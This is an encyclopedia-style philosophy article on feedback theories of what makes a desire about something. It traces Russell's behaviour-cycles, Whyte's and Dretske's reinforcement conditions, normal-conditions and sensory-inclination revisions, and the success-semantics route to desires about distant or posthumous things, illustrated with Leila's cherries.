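# Feedback accounts of the content of desires

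## What it takes for a desire to be about something

A desire is a state of mind in which a person or an animal wants something, such as cherries, warmth, or a friend's recovery. Philosophers call the thing wanted the content of the desire. Feedback accounts are theories on which this content depends on how the results of acting on the desire affect the agent. The results may end the desire, strengthen the habit that produced them, correct a movement halfway through, or put the agent off the thing for good. A philosopher who holds a feedback account tries to work out from one or more of these effects what the desire was for.

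The term "feedback accounts" covers a family of proposals, from Bertrand Russell's in the 1920s to Timothy Schroeder's in the 2000s. Their proponents disagree about which kind of feedback matters.

### Desire and content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel the urge for one if she can't, enjoy the thought of it, keep returning to that thought, and judge tea to be a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, things appearing good, the pull on attention, or, in Schroeder's theory, a kind of unconscious learning driven by reward.

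These accounts mostly try to explain what makes a state a desire rather than some other state. Their definitions begin "for an organism to desire *p* is for it to...", and *p* appears again in the second half. A theory of content also has to explain why the desire has *p* as its content.

Most theorists take *p* to be a state of affairs rather than an object. Some philosophers think desires can simply be for objects, as the sentence "Nora wants tea" suggests, partly because animals seem to want things without grasping propositions. But there is a fact about what would count as Nora getting what she wants, including whether she has to drink the tea or only possess it, and whether she has to drink it soon. Once those details are settled, there is little reason not to say that her desire is for a state of affairs, such as her drinking a cup of tea in the near future.

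The content of a desire is also more fine-grained than the object it is about. In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann describes Chuck, who desires, of the hemlock in front of him, to drink it. This description leaves open whether Chuck wants to die or is merely thirsty.

### Direction of fit

A belief and a desire can have the same content. A woman can believe that there are cherries in her bag, or she can want there to be. The two attitudes are usually distinguished by their "direction of fit". A belief should match the world, while a desire is met when the world comes to match it. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates this with a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has "butter" on his list but buys margarine, he has bought the wrong thing, whereas if the detective then writes "butter", he has recorded the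 purchase wrongly.

It is much less clear what the metaphor amounts to. Anscombe seems to have meant something normative, according to Sobel and Copp. They also quote Mark Platts's formula, which Platts himself did not endorse, that beliefs should change to fit the world and the world, crudely, should change to fit our desires. Michael Smith tried to do without the "should". On his version, a belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the agent perceives that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* tends to persist. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts this version with the normative ones. Sobel and Copp see problems with the role Smith gives this perception. Counterexamples to the tendency are also easy to find. People see a stick half under water as bent and still believe that it is straight. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because he can't reach them. The Stanford Encyclopedia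 of Philosophy finds little sign that a consensus is coming.

Both versions pose a deeper problem for a theory of content, because "match" and "perceives that not-*p*" presuppose that the state already has a content which the world could match or fail to match. Direction of fit distinguishes beliefs from desires once they have contents, but it doesn't help explain how they acquire them.

### Getting it, enjoying it, ceasing to want it

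Leila wants to eat cherries this afternoon. She buys some, enjoys a handful and thinks no more about them. The word "satisfied" covers three things that have happened here. Fulfilment means that what she wanted has happened, whether or not she noticed. Felt satisfaction is her experience of getting what she wanted. Cessation means that the desire has stopped influencing her behaviour, for whatever reason.

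Fulfilling a desire, enjoying what one gets and ceasing to want it often happen together, but they can occur separately. In Baumann's example, Annie eats the ham sandwich she wanted and is as hungry as before. On another day she gets cheese instead and likes it better than she would have liked the ham. *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw 2019) mentions an insatiable desire to eat, which continues even while it is being fulfilled, and a pill that erases the appetite without fulfilling the desire or giving any enjoyment.

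The literature uses "satisfaction" inconsistently, to mean fulfilment, a pleasant feeling, or what Shaw calls normal termination. A desire to eat terminates normally when food ends it through the body's mechanisms of satiation. "Normal" here refers to biological function, not statistics, so the idea is close to teleosemantics, the family of theories that ground content in functions, usually ones acquired by selection or learning.

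This confusion matters because philosophers test theories of content against intuitions about when a desire is "satisfied". Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway so as not to offend his host. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley think it is wrong to say that his earlier desire was satisfied, and equally wrong to say that it was frustrated if he goes to bed without eating. So they propose a third status, "cancelled", and a more complicated theory of desire. Shaw thinks the puzzle arises from an ambiguity in "satisfied". What Tom had wanted did happen, but eating could not have ended his desire, because the desire was already over. This seems right, and it is a good reason to ask which of the three things any intuition about "satisfaction" concerns.

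### Is fulfilment just truth?

Many philosophers think fulfilment is to desires what truth is to beliefs. Dennis Stampe calls it "truth by a different name". On this view, if Leila wants to eat cherries, her desire is fulfilled in exactly the situations in which she eats them.

Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that someone can want to do something without having a desire that any way of doing it would fulfil. Their example is Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Her path to the refrigerator is clear, but she stays where she is. Earlier writers had relied on the intuition that spoiled milk would not give Millie what she wants, which others did not share. Grant and Phillips-Brown argue instead from behaviour, on the premise that agents are disposed to do what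 they believe will fulfil their desires. If Millie had a desire that any drink of milk would fulfil, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, since it is the only milk she believes she can get. She is not disposed to drink it, so she has no such desire, although it is true that she wants to drink milk.

An opponent can object to that last clause by saying that Millie spoke loosely and, strictly, wants *fresh* milk. One can reply by comparing her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris but tells people at a London party that she lives in Paris. If pressed, Brigitte has to take this back, whereas Millie, asked whether she wants milk or fresh milk, can say both. Another objection seems more promising: Millie may have a disposition to drink any milk, but disgust blocks it. The argument needs this disposition to be absent, and from the outside an absent disposition looks much the same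 as one that is always outweighed.

Even if the argument works, it shows only that the words "she wants to drink milk" can be true without specifying everything that would fulfil the desire. One can accept this and still define the content as whatever state of affairs would fulfil the desire, while admitting that our reports usually give only part of that content. But a theory of content becomes harder to give, because it has to explain both why Leila's desire is for cherries and why rotten cherries would not fulfil it.

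### What a naturalistic account has to deliver

A naturalistic account explains content in terms the natural sciences could accept, such as causes, probabilities and changes in behaviour. It has to explain, without using words like "about" or "wants", why Leila's desire is for cherries and not for red fruit, sugar, a certain taste, or the end of a craving. She gets all of these at once when she eats a cherry.

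Behaviour alone is not enough to show what a desire is about. If Leila reaches into a bowl, this is a sign that she wants cherries if she believes it holds cherries, but a sign that she wants olives if she believes it holds olives. The action-based theory of desire has this gap because it relies on what the agent believes. Explaining the contents of beliefs by the desires they help to fulfil is then circular. J. T. Whyte, who is the source of the cherry example, tried to avoid this circle with "basic" desires, whose content can be fixed without first knowing the content of any belief.

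It is also hard for a feedback account to avoid using the words it is supposed to explain. In a case that Baumann borrows from Donald Davidson's work on action, Abe wants to kill Kay while they are climbing. The desire makes him so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope, and Kay falls to his death. Abe's desire caused the movement that brought about what he desired, but this is not the kind of success that should count. Ruling the case out on the grounds that Abe did not let go *intentionally* would use one of the words the account has to explain.

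An account of desire must also allow for the fact that people sometimes say, correctly, that they wished for one thing and were satisfied with another. Wittgenstein complained that on Russell's use of "wishing", it makes no sense to say that a pear satisfied someone who wished for an apple.

### Five test cases

Each of these cases separates fulfilment from some effect on the agent that a theorist might want to use in its place.

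- **The desire that nothing ever fulfils.** Leila wants cherries and never gets any. Wittgenstein told his Cambridge students, as Baumann reports, that what you now wish cannot be a matter of future experience, because the wish may never come true. A feedback account has to fall back on what *would* have happened if she had got them. That is easy enough to imagine with cherries. It is harder with Baumann's own example, a desire to travel to Paris from far away within ten minutes and at little cost.
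- **Imitation cherries.** Leila wants real cherries because she thinks they are healthier, but she can't taste the difference. She eats imitations, the desire goes away, and next time she returns to the same stall. The effects on her are just what real cherries would have produced, and the desire remains unfulfilled.
- **Cherries in the bag.** Leila wants to have some cherries, and someone slips a few into her bag while she is looking the other way. Now she has them. Her desire carries on as before, she feels nothing, and she learns nothing. This case and the imitations are both Whyte's.
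- **The blow to the stomach.** If I wanted an apple and someone punched me in the stomach so that I lost my appetite, Wittgenstein wrote, then by Russell's reasoning the punch was what I wanted all along. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, has a less violent version in which a glass of sour milk puts an end to a desire for food.
- **The wish about what happens after one's death.** Leila wants a cherry tree on her grave. Chandler lists the desire to be cremated and the desire that one's distant descendants should prosper. By the time such a desire is fulfilled there is no agent left for the result to act on.

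### Four kinds of feedback

"Feedback" is a loose word. Here, a feedback signal is a state of the agent that is caused by the results of her behaviour and that alters her later behaviour or her desires. Such signals can play at least four different roles, and the test cases raise more serious problems for some of these roles than for others.

The simplest kind of feedback is the ending of the desire, as when Leila eats the cherries and stops looking for them. One occasion is enough for this. A theorist who relies on it holds that the desire was for whatever stopped the search. The blow to the stomach is an objection to this view, because a blow could also stop the search without being what Leila wanted.

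Reinforcement takes longer because it shows up only when the same desire comes back. In Chandler's example, a person who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and finds some. Getting the chocolate ends the desire and also makes a trip to the fridge more likely the next time the desire is active. Sour milk ends a desire for food without making anyone more likely to drink it again. Adding reinforcement therefore handles the cases of the sour milk and the punch, but not the imitation cherries, which send Leila back to the stall just as real ones would.

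Error reduction happens while the desire is still at work. As Leila reaches for the bowl, she sees how far her hand still has to go, and her arm closes the gap. A thermostat does something similar when it compares a room's temperature with a set value and switches the heating on or off. This similarity is a problem for anyone who wants to explain the content of desires by error reduction. Baumann points out that Russell needs some way to distinguish an animal's behaviour from the working of a thermostat, and wonders whether feelings of discomfort and pleasure could be enough to do so. Without an answer, it is hard to see why the thermostat does not want the room to be warm.

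Lastly, experience can revise the desire itself. The cherries disappoint Leila, and the following week she doesn't want any. Reinforcement would have changed only what she does about her desire. *Desire's Own Reasons* starts from how desires are regulated and updated in this way and argues that the standard of correctness for a desire is subjective satisfaction, as distinct from fulfilment. Baumann finds a related link in what a rational person can believe about herself. "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me" sounds close to paradoxical if it means that the apple won't satisfy her in any way. But Leila can only be disappointed in the cherries if she wanted cherries, so her desire seems to have had its content before the disappointment revised it.

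## Desires identified by what stops them and what is learned from success

### Russell's behaviour-cycles

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell argued that desire begins with discomfort. The discomfort makes a person or an animal restless, the restlessness lasts until something stops it, and whatever stops it is what the creature wanted. Russell was rejecting the ordinary view, on which a desire starts with an image of what is wanted, and any discomfort or effort follows as an effect. On that view, "I hope it will rain" and "I expect it will rain" express different attitudes to the same content, an image of rain. Russell admitted that nobody could refute this view by logic, but he thought it "radically mistaken".

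Russell drew partly on psychoanalysis, whose patients professed one aim and acted in ways that served another. In his own example, people who hate someone have an impulse to hurt him, so they come to believe that he is wicked and that punishment will reform him. They think they want to reform him, but their actions are better suited to causing him pain. Russell doubted that most such people are hiding anything from themselves. He thought that they have never studied their own actions, and that an outsider who does study them is a better judge of what they want.

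With animals, outside observation is all anyone has. A hungry animal is restless, goes to places where there is often food, sniffs and peers about, hurries towards any food it senses, eats, and then perhaps lies down and sleeps. Russell used the word "hunger" for this pattern and left the animal's mind out of it. His definitions come to this:

- A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and goes on until it does, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it.
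- The *purpose* of a cycle is the result that ends it, normally by bringing on a spell of quiescence.
- An animal *desires* that purpose for as long as the cycle is under way.

The animal doesn't have to think of the result beforehand. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the fledglings, so Russell supposed that at each stage an impulse pushes it into the next act. In people, the push usually comes from an unpleasant sensation, such as the feeling of an empty stomach.

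Russell also defined discomfort by its effects. A sensation is uncomfortable if it causes movements that tend to end it, and pleasant if it causes no movements or only movements that tend to prolong it. If discomfort is only a matter of what causes what, a thermostat's low reading is close to being uncomfortable, so feelings do not clearly separate a hungry animal from a heating system. Russell's summary requires movements that depend on the special properties of nervous tissue, which excludes thermostats and everything else without nerves. But he gives no reason why nerves should make the difference between wanting something and not wanting it.

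The theory allows people to be wrong about what they want. Russell called a desire "conscious" when the person also has a true belief about what will end it, and only experience can show what will. People are rarely wrong about hunger because everyone has eaten before, but those with little experience of erotic desire are often wrong about it. A mistake can also create a new desire. Russell imagines a man whose lover has jilted him. He wants revenge but is too vain and too civilised to admit it, so he decides that he wants to travel round the world. He now really does want to travel, but when he goes, the East disappoints him. When he hears that someone has jilted her in turn, he feels what he takes for sincere sympathy, and the tropical islands suddenly seem much more beautiful to him.

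Russell's theory is most attractive in this case, because it explains how a man can get exactly what he says he wants and still be restless, and it provides a way to find out what else he wanted. But even in this case, Russell needed the journey to fulfil one desire while leaving another in place. He called the desire to travel "secondary" and said that fulfilling it doesn't bring thorough satisfaction. So how the man feels when he arrives is an imperfect guide to whether he wanted to go there.

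### The punch in the stomach

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of a punch that ends a desire for an apple. He meant it to show that a theory identifying desires by what stops them fails at once. According to Baumann, Wittgenstein's earliest surviving criticisms of such theories date from before Russell began to defend one.

Russell can reply to the example of the punch. The punch hurts, so the person who receives it doubles up and clutches his stomach. By Russell's definitions, this is a new behaviour-cycle that interrupts the search for an apple before it reaches its purpose. But this reply relies on the pain. If someone slips Leila a pill that erases her appetite without her feeling anything, like the one Shaw describes, her search for cherries ends in perfect quiescence. Russell's definitions then imply that she had wanted the pill.

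To deal with this, Baumann suggests requiring that the relief come about through behaviour that the discomfort caused. This would rule out cases where somebody puts a happy-making drug in his coffee, or a falling branch happens to scratch his itchy elbow. It would also rule out the case of the pill that someone slips to Leila. The requirement doesn't help when someone brings the wrong outcome on herself. In Chandler's case of the sour milk, hunger can send a person to the fridge, where she finds the milk, drinks it and no longer wants to eat. This meets the requirement, because her hunger caused the behaviour that ended it.

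Baumann would add that the ending has to be pleasant, which would exclude the milk. But this makes felt satisfaction the test of what a desire was for, and Wittgenstein's other complaint was that people can enjoy a substitute. If a pear pleases someone who wished for an apple, then by this test he wished for a pear.

Russell might appeal to the word "tends", since looking for food tends to lead to food and rarely leads to a punch. Nicholas Griffin considered a statistical reading of Russell along these lines, but neither he nor Baumann finds it adequate. Chandler mentions in passing that a lifetime of failure can end a strong ambition, which helps to show why. If the ambition is grand enough, the efforts may well tend to produce failure, and failure does end them, but nobody with such an ambition wants to fail.

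Russell's exception for accidents doesn't help much either. He defined an accident as physical laws taking over and moving the body mechanically, as when an animal falls over a cliff. A punch that takes away an appetite works at least partly through the nerves, so it doesn't clearly fit this definition. Baumann objects that we can't say what counts as an accident until we know what the behaviour-cycle was. Following Anthony Kenny and Griffin, he adds that we can't tell from the movements alone whether they form one long cycle or a broken one followed by a complete one. An observer who knows what the animal wants can easily tell where its search was interrupted, but Russell was trying to work out what it wants from where the search ends.

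The punch example shows that a desire's ending is not enough to fix its content. Wittgenstein went further and concluded that the relation between a wish and its content is logical, and that Russell had replaced it with a causal one. He wrote that a wish "seems already to know what will or would satisfy it", even if that thing can't be found anywhere. The claim that an apple will relieve a certain feeling is a hypothesis that could be false, but the claim that an apple would fulfil the wish for an apple is not a hypothesis. Baumann thinks that Russell's causal account of this relation cannot be repaired.

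If the argument worked, it would defeat every feedback account, and it seems too quick for that. The front-door key opens the front door by definition, but we can still ask why this piece of metal is the front-door key, and the answer involves its shape and the inside of the lock. Similarly, a philosopher can agree that an apple trivially fulfils the wish for an apple and still ask why a certain brain state is that wish, which feedback might explain.

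Wittgenstein's point does count against what Russell said about self-knowledge. Russell believed that we discover our own motives as we discover other people's, by observing actions and inferring the desire behind them. This may be true of the jilted traveller, but someone who says "I'd like an apple" has not usually inferred the desire from their own actions.

### Adding reinforcement

J. T. Whyte approached the content of desires through success semantics, a theory of belief. On this theory, a belief is true in whatever circumstances the actions it helps to cause would fulfil the agent's desires. Suppose Leila wants cherries and reaches into a bowl because she believes there are cherries in it. Her action will succeed if the bowl holds cherries, and that is why her belief is about cherries. A natural parallel is that a desire is for whatever the actions it helps to cause would bring about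 if the agent's beliefs were true.

These two principles fit together, but they do not determine the contents of beliefs and desires. Suppose a perverse interpreter maintains that Leila wants olives and believes that the bowl contains them. If it did, reaching in would get her olives, so both principles hold for olives just as they do for cherries. The interpretation looks wrong only when one considers what would happen next. Eating an olive from the bowl would not end Leila's search or teach her to return to that bowl when she felt the same way again.

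In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), Whyte proposed using both of these effects to fix the contents of basic desires. The first is Russell's condition, and Russell had also come close to the second. He noticed that an animal falling over a cliff struggles until it hits the ground and then lies still, which looks like a behaviour-cycle with landing as its purpose. He denied that the animal wanted to land, partly because, if it survives, "it tends not to repeat the experience." But he left this observation out of his definitions.

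Whyte did not state his conditions formally, so Chandler reconstructed them. Let D be a desire and G an outcome. Then G is what D is for if and only if

1. D leads to some action A, which brings about G, and G in turn puts an end to D; and
2. the ending of D makes it more likely that D will cause A in future.

Both of Chandler's conditions need adjustment. The first concerns what the desire actually causes, so a desire that never leads to anything would have no content. If Leila never got her cherries, she would not have wanted anything in particular. Asking what an outcome *would* do if it came about avoids this problem. The second condition has to depend on how the desire ends. Sour milk ends hunger as surely as a good meal does, so if the ending alone strengthened habits, people would get into the habit of drinking sour milk.

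There is a smaller problem with "more likely". If Leila already goes to the same stall every time she wants cherries, success can't make another visit any more likely than it was. The comparison should be with what she would do if the visit had not paid off. With these changes, D is a basic desire for O if and only if

1. O would put an end to D; and
2. O would do so in a way that reinforces whatever action A led to it, so that Pr(A when D is next active, if A led to O) > Pr(A when D is next active, if A did not lead to O).

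The test cases can be set against these two conditions. The last column gives the answer that a theory of content ought to reach.

| What happens | Does it end the desire? | Does it reinforce what led to it? | Does it fulfil the desire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila eats real cherries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A blow takes away her appetite | Yes | No | No |
| She eats imitation cherries | Yes | Yes | No |
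| Cherries go into her bag unnoticed | No | No | Yes |

Whyte's second condition rules out the blow, even if Leila provokes it. If she takes cherries from a stall and the owner hits her, she becomes less likely to try this again. But the two conditions are not sufficient, because the imitation cherries meet both and are not what she wants. Nor are the conditions necessary, since the cherries in the bag are exactly what she wants and meet neither.

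The painless pill is still a problem. Suppose Leila is busy, takes a pill that ends her hunger, and gets on with her work. She may well take another the next time she is hungry at an awkward moment. The pill has then ended her hunger and reinforced her pill-taking, but it would be odd to conclude that her hunger was for a pill all along. Whyte could plausibly reply that another desire, to get on with her work, was responsible for the reinforcement. But then the theory needs a way to determine which desire a given piece of learning belongs to, and the second condition covers only what she does when she is next hungry.

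### Dretske's version

Chandler considers the account in Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) similar to Whyte's. For Dretske, a desire for R is a state that makes R reinforcing. For example, when a thirsty rat presses a lever and gets water, the water strengthens its habit of pressing the lever. Once the rat has drunk enough, water no longer has that effect. Thirst makes water reinforcing, so on this account thirst is a desire for water.

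Unlike Whyte, Dretske doesn't require R to end the desire. This is an advantage with salted peanuts. The first peanut makes most people want another, so by Whyte's first condition they did not want a peanut. Whyte might say that they wanted a whole bowl, which is probably close to the truth for most people. But that answer would not work for Shaw's desire to eat, which no amount of food will end. Dretske's formula accounts for both desires, provided that eating still reinforces what led to it.

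Suppose the man at the cherry stall plays music that Leila likes, and the music is part of why she keeps going back. The music reinforces her visits, but she goes there for cherries, so Dretske's formula may seem to include too much in the content of her desire. On Whyte's account, the music fails the first condition because hearing it doesn't end her desire for cherries. Dretske would have to say that the music would draw her back whether or not she wanted cherries, so her desire for cherries isn't what makes it reinforcing. This seems right, but it depends heavily on the word "makes". To apply the formula, one has to know how Leila would respond to the music both when she wants cherries and when she doesn't.

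Neither version helps with the other two cases. As long as Leila can't taste the difference, her desire makes imitation cherries as reinforcing as real ones. Cherries that she never notices don't reinforce anything. Dretske's wider theory also appeals to functions that internal states acquire through learning, but the reinforcement formula by itself does no better than Whyte's.

### Normal conditions

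Whyte recognised these two failures and attributed them to the circumstances. Leila can't tell real cherries from imitations or see what is going on behind her back. He therefore revised the theory so that a basic desire is for whatever would, under *normal* conditions, end it and reinforce the behaviour.

It is difficult to say what "normal" means. If normal conditions are those in which an outcome ends and reinforces a desire if and only if it fulfils that desire, the theory uses fulfilment to explain fulfilment. "Normal" cannot mean "usual" either, because people can be wrong most of the time. If most of the stalls in town sold imitations, Leila would usually go home content with imitations, but she would still want real cherries. Whyte rejected both definitions and suggested that the effects of an outcome count if they would persist however much the agent's perception improved. With a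 better palate, Leila would notice that the cherries were imitations, and they would no longer end her desire.

Adding a third condition, that the first two must survive any improvement in perception, excludes the imitations but can't bring in the cherries in the bag, because they already fail the first two. Whyte's idea works for both cases only if the conditions apply to the improved agent from the start. D is then for O if, once the agent's perception was good enough, O would end D and reinforce the behaviour that led to O, and would continue to do so with any further improvement. With sharper senses, Leila would notice that her bag was heavier and stop looking for cherries, and next time she might stand near the friend who had put them there.

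Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular. To decide what improves my perception, she wrote, "assumptions have to be made about what I want". A change that helps someone tell cherries apart may not help them read small print, and whether it counts as an improvement seems to depend on what they want.

One reply is that an improvement might just be an increase in the number of differences the agent can detect and respond to, whether or not she cares about them. That definition doesn't refer to what she wants, so the charge fails as Hattiangadi put it. But the reply creates other problems.

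One problem is that most improvements in a person's ability to discriminate seem irrelevant to what she desires. Imagine that Leila becomes able to tell one subatomic particle from another. We can't tell what would then end her desire for cherries, and the answer hardly seems to bear on what she wants this afternoon. The improvements that matter let her tell real cherries from imitations, or a bag with cherries in it from a bag without. We pick these out because we know that she wants to have real cherries, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

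A second problem is that better perception can change what people want. Leila is now happy with cherries over a wide range of acidity. If her palate became finer, she might want only cherries with one particular degree of acidity. Most of the cherries that would have pleased her before would then fail to end her desire, so by Whyte's test they were never what she wanted. The test wrongly treats a change in her desire as evidence of what she wanted before. People who learn about wine often stop enjoying cheap wine, but it doesn't follow that they had wanted good wine all along.

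Whyte would have to count only improvements that don't change the desire's content. Requiring that D remain the same brain state doesn't ensure this, because the same state might come to have a different content as the systems around it change. And requiring that D keep the same content assumes that we already know what that content is. So Hattiangadi seems to have been right that the theory is circular, although the circularity is less obvious than she suggested.

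### Wanting a taste

Another response keeps Whyte's original conditions but applies them to different desires. In *Success Semantics*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Shojaeenejad (2017) argues that Whyte picked the wrong examples. A fake chocolate with the right taste, smell and crunch would satisfy a desire for chocolate and reinforce what led to it. But people also want the taste itself, which the fake does provide. Shojaeenejad calls desires for one's own experiences "immediate desires". Defenders of the idea later preferred the term "sensory inclinations", and included the urges that go with itches, hunger, thirst and pain.

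The diagnosis behind this seems correct. Leila wants real cherries because she believes that they are healthier. If the stallholder told her that hers were imitations, her desire would come back, and if he lied to her about real ones, she might throw them away. The cherries' effect on her desire therefore depends on what she believes about them. A basic desire was supposed to get its content without the help of beliefs, so by that standard this one was never basic. Nor was her desire to have cherries in her bag, since she stops looking only when she believes that they are there. Russell already thought that people who want universal admiration can get a good part of the satisfaction simply by believing that they have it.

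The sensory proposal applies the conditions to an inclination SI and an internal state E of the agent, such as a cherry-like taste. SI is an inclination for E if and only if E would end SI in a way that reinforces whatever led to E for the next time SI is active. The definition no longer mentions "normal conditions", so the problem of defining better perception no longer arises.

The blow still fails, because it doesn't reinforce what led to it, but the results for the cherries change. Imitation cherries taste like cherries, so they fulfil the inclination, which is the right result for someone who only wanted the taste. Cherries lying in a bag produce no taste, so the inclination persists, as it should. In both cases that defeated Whyte, the outcome could occur without the agent noticing, or she could think it had occurred when it had not. Either is much less likely when the outcome is an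 experience.

Supporters of the proposal deny that Leila has to believe she is tasting something like a cherry before the taste can have any effect. A human infant or a vole may like a taste, stop seeking it once it has had enough, and repeat what produced it, even if it can't form any thought about its own experiences. Much the same is true of adults who are too busy to reflect. If this is right, the experience can have its effects without a belief, and a theory of content can start from sensory inclinations without being circular. The theory then has to explain beliefs, and desires for things other than experiences, in terms of these inclinations.

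The proposal also preserves part of Russell's account of self-deception. A woman who craves the taste of cherries may think she wants real cherries. If she finds that imitation cherries end the craving just as well, she learns that her desire was for the taste.

But the two conditions fit sensory inclinations less well than one might expect. Some of these inclinations are for a pleasant experience to continue. Such an inclination stays active while it is being fulfilled, so fulfilment doesn't end it. It ends when the person has had enough, so by the first condition its content would be having had enough. Even a simple taste for cherries raises this difficulty, since one mouthful often leads to another. Dretske's version would do better here because it requires only that the taste be reinforcing while the inclination lasts. Adopting it would mean giving up Russell's starting idea, that what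 ends a desire is a clue to its content.

Defenders of the proposal take hunger to be an inclination for the experience of taking in food. But a pill that removed the pangs would also end the inclination, and it could reinforce the taking of pills. As far as the agent's own states are concerned, a meal and the pill have in common that they stop the pangs. So the conditions seem to favour the view that hunger is an inclination for the pangs to stop, with eating only one way to stop them. This kind of account is believable for an itch, more doubtful for hunger, and seems wrong for a taste that someone seeks out when she isn't hungry.

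Experiences may also have contents of their own, which complicates the account. Many philosophers think that a pain in the foot, for example, represents damage to the foot. An inclination for the pain to stop is then about a state that is itself about something, and the content of that state needs explaining too. One option is to leave this to a separate theory of perception, such as one on which an experience represents whatever it reliably varies with. Another is to explain both contents together. On this view, the inclination gets its content from what ends and reinforces it, while the pain represents damage because the behaviour that the pain and inclination jointly produce, such as reaching for the foot, would bring relief if the damage were there. Supporters think this avoids circularity, because the explanation of the inclination's content does not depend on the explanation of the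 pain's. But it still relies on the conditions about ending and reinforcement, which face the problems with pleasures and pills just described.

The greatest drawback is that the theory no longer directly explains Leila's desire for cherries. At this level it can't distinguish her from someone who is mistaken about what she wants. Two women might both say that they want real cherries, though one wants only the taste and doesn't realise it, while the other cares about getting the real thing. Both unknowingly eat imitations, go home content, and return to the same stall the following week. They behave differently only when someone tells them what they have been eating, at which point the first doesn't mind and has another, while the second asks for her money back.

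## From simple wants to desires for distant or unnoticed things

Leila's wish for a cherry tree on her grave can't get its content from anything the tree does to her, because she will be dead. It helped to ask what the cherries she never got *would* have done to her, but that doesn't work here, because this desire can't come true while she is alive to respond.

Leila's efforts do end, though, once the cemetery has agreed in writing. She stops thinking about the tree, and she would happily deal with the same office again. By Whyte's conditions of ending and reinforcement, then, she wanted a letter from the cemetery. But Whyte never meant the conditions to cover such cases. As Chandler reports, Whyte thought that desires about what happens after one's death get their content from the beliefs that guide people in acting on them.

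### Two linked principles

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Facts and Propositions" (1927), which discusses a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that this is what makes its behaviour amount to a belief that they are poisonous. He explicitly excluded beliefs that people express in words, as Nanay (2013) stresses in *Success Semantics: The Sequel*. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs and paired it with a principle for desires. Stated exactly, the two are:

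- *The belief principle.* B is the belief that *p* if *p* would guarantee the success of any action that B and a desire jointly cause, where success means that the action fulfils the desire.
- *The desire principle.* D is a desire for O if any action that D causes would be sure to bring about O, provided that the beliefs behind the action were true.

Each principle relies on the other, so on their own they go round in a circle.

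Definitions that refer to each other can still be useful. When a theory's terms are defined by reference to one another, philosophers often replace them with variables and claim only that some states stand in the relations the theory describes. Here the claim would be that states of two kinds jointly cause behaviour, and that this behaviour gives states of one kind a property F whenever states of the other kind have a property T. Shojaeenejad thinks this claim is too weak. It doesn't determine whether T is truth and F is fulfilment or the reverse, let alone whether Leila wants cherries or olives.

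Whyte's solution was to fix the contents of a few basic desires by feedback and use the two principles to work out the rest. Shojaeenejad's "immediate desires" for one's own experiences suit this purpose better than Whyte's examples, because feedback affects them whatever the agent believes. Suppose Leila is confident that pressing a certain button won't give her the taste of cherries. If it does, she will still be more inclined to press it the next time she craves the taste. Appealing to immediate desires therefore answers the charge of circularity, provided that feedback determines their content. It doesn't yet explain how people come to have desires about distant or unnoticed things, such as a grave.

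### From a taste to a tree

Leila's wish for a tree can be built up from a craving in three steps.

1. *A basic desire.* Leila has a craving, and feedback settles that it is for the taste of cherries.
2. *A belief.* Leila is also in a state B. When she has the craving, B makes her ring a nursery and give her home address. The call will get her the taste if the nursery delivers fruiting cherry trees to any address. So, by the belief principle, B is the belief that it does.
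3. *A non-basic desire.* Leila is in a further state D. Together with B, it makes her ring the nursery, pay in advance and give the location of her burial plot. If B is true, this will result in a cherry tree on her grave. So, by the desire principle, that is what D is for.

Feedback is needed only for the craving. Nothing has to happen to Leila when the tree arrives at the cemetery.

The same method handles the counterexamples to Whyte's original conditions. Leila's desire to have cherries in her bag leads to actions that would put cherries there if her beliefs were true, so a friend who slips some in fulfils it even if she doesn't notice. Her desire for real cherries leads her to go to a stall she believes sells them. If that belief were true, she would get real ones, so imitations don't fulfil the desire, however content she is with them. But this account of the second case assumes that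 she already has beliefs about real cherries, as distinct from things that taste like cherries, and it is hard to explain how such beliefs could come from a craving for a taste.

### Chandler's objection

The second step involved only Leila's craving, but the belief principle covers *any* desire with which B would combine. Chandler argues that we therefore can't use B to learn the content of a non-basic desire. If B guides action only in combination with the craving, we can work out what B is about, but there is no other desire whose content it could help us find. If B also combines with D, we can't say what would make B true until we know what would fulfil D, which is what we wanted to use B to find out.

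Leila's craving alone doesn't show that B is about trees, though it seemed clear that it was. Suppose someone maintains that B is the belief that the nursery delivers boxes of cherries to any address. A box would give Leila the taste just as well. On this interpretation, D is a desire for a box of cherries on her grave, and both principles hold for boxes as well as they do for trees. This is the same problem raised by the perverse interpreter who thought that Leila wanted olives, except that now everyone agrees about what she craves.

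Shojaeenejad builds up content level by level. Level-1 beliefs, such as the belief that there is juice in the fridge with a cherry-like taste, get their contents only from the immediate desires they serve. These beliefs then give content to level-2 desires, such as wanting a bottle of that juice in the fridge. Those desires, together with the immediate ones, give content to level-2 beliefs, such as the belief that a certain supermarket stocks the brand. In general, the contents of beliefs at level *n* depend on desires at level *n* and below, and the contents of desires at level *n* + 1 depend on beliefs at level *n* and below, so no desire depends on a belief at its own level.

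This avoids Chandler's objection as he stated it. To find the content of a level-1 belief, we now need to know only what would fulfil the immediate desires it combines with, not every desire. But B still combines with D, and if B's content comes from the craving alone, B is little more than the belief that ringing the nursery brings something that tastes of cherries. The desire principle then implies that Leila wants something cherry-flavoured on her grave. If we use D to correct this reading of B, we need to know what D is a desire for, which is Chandler's problem again.

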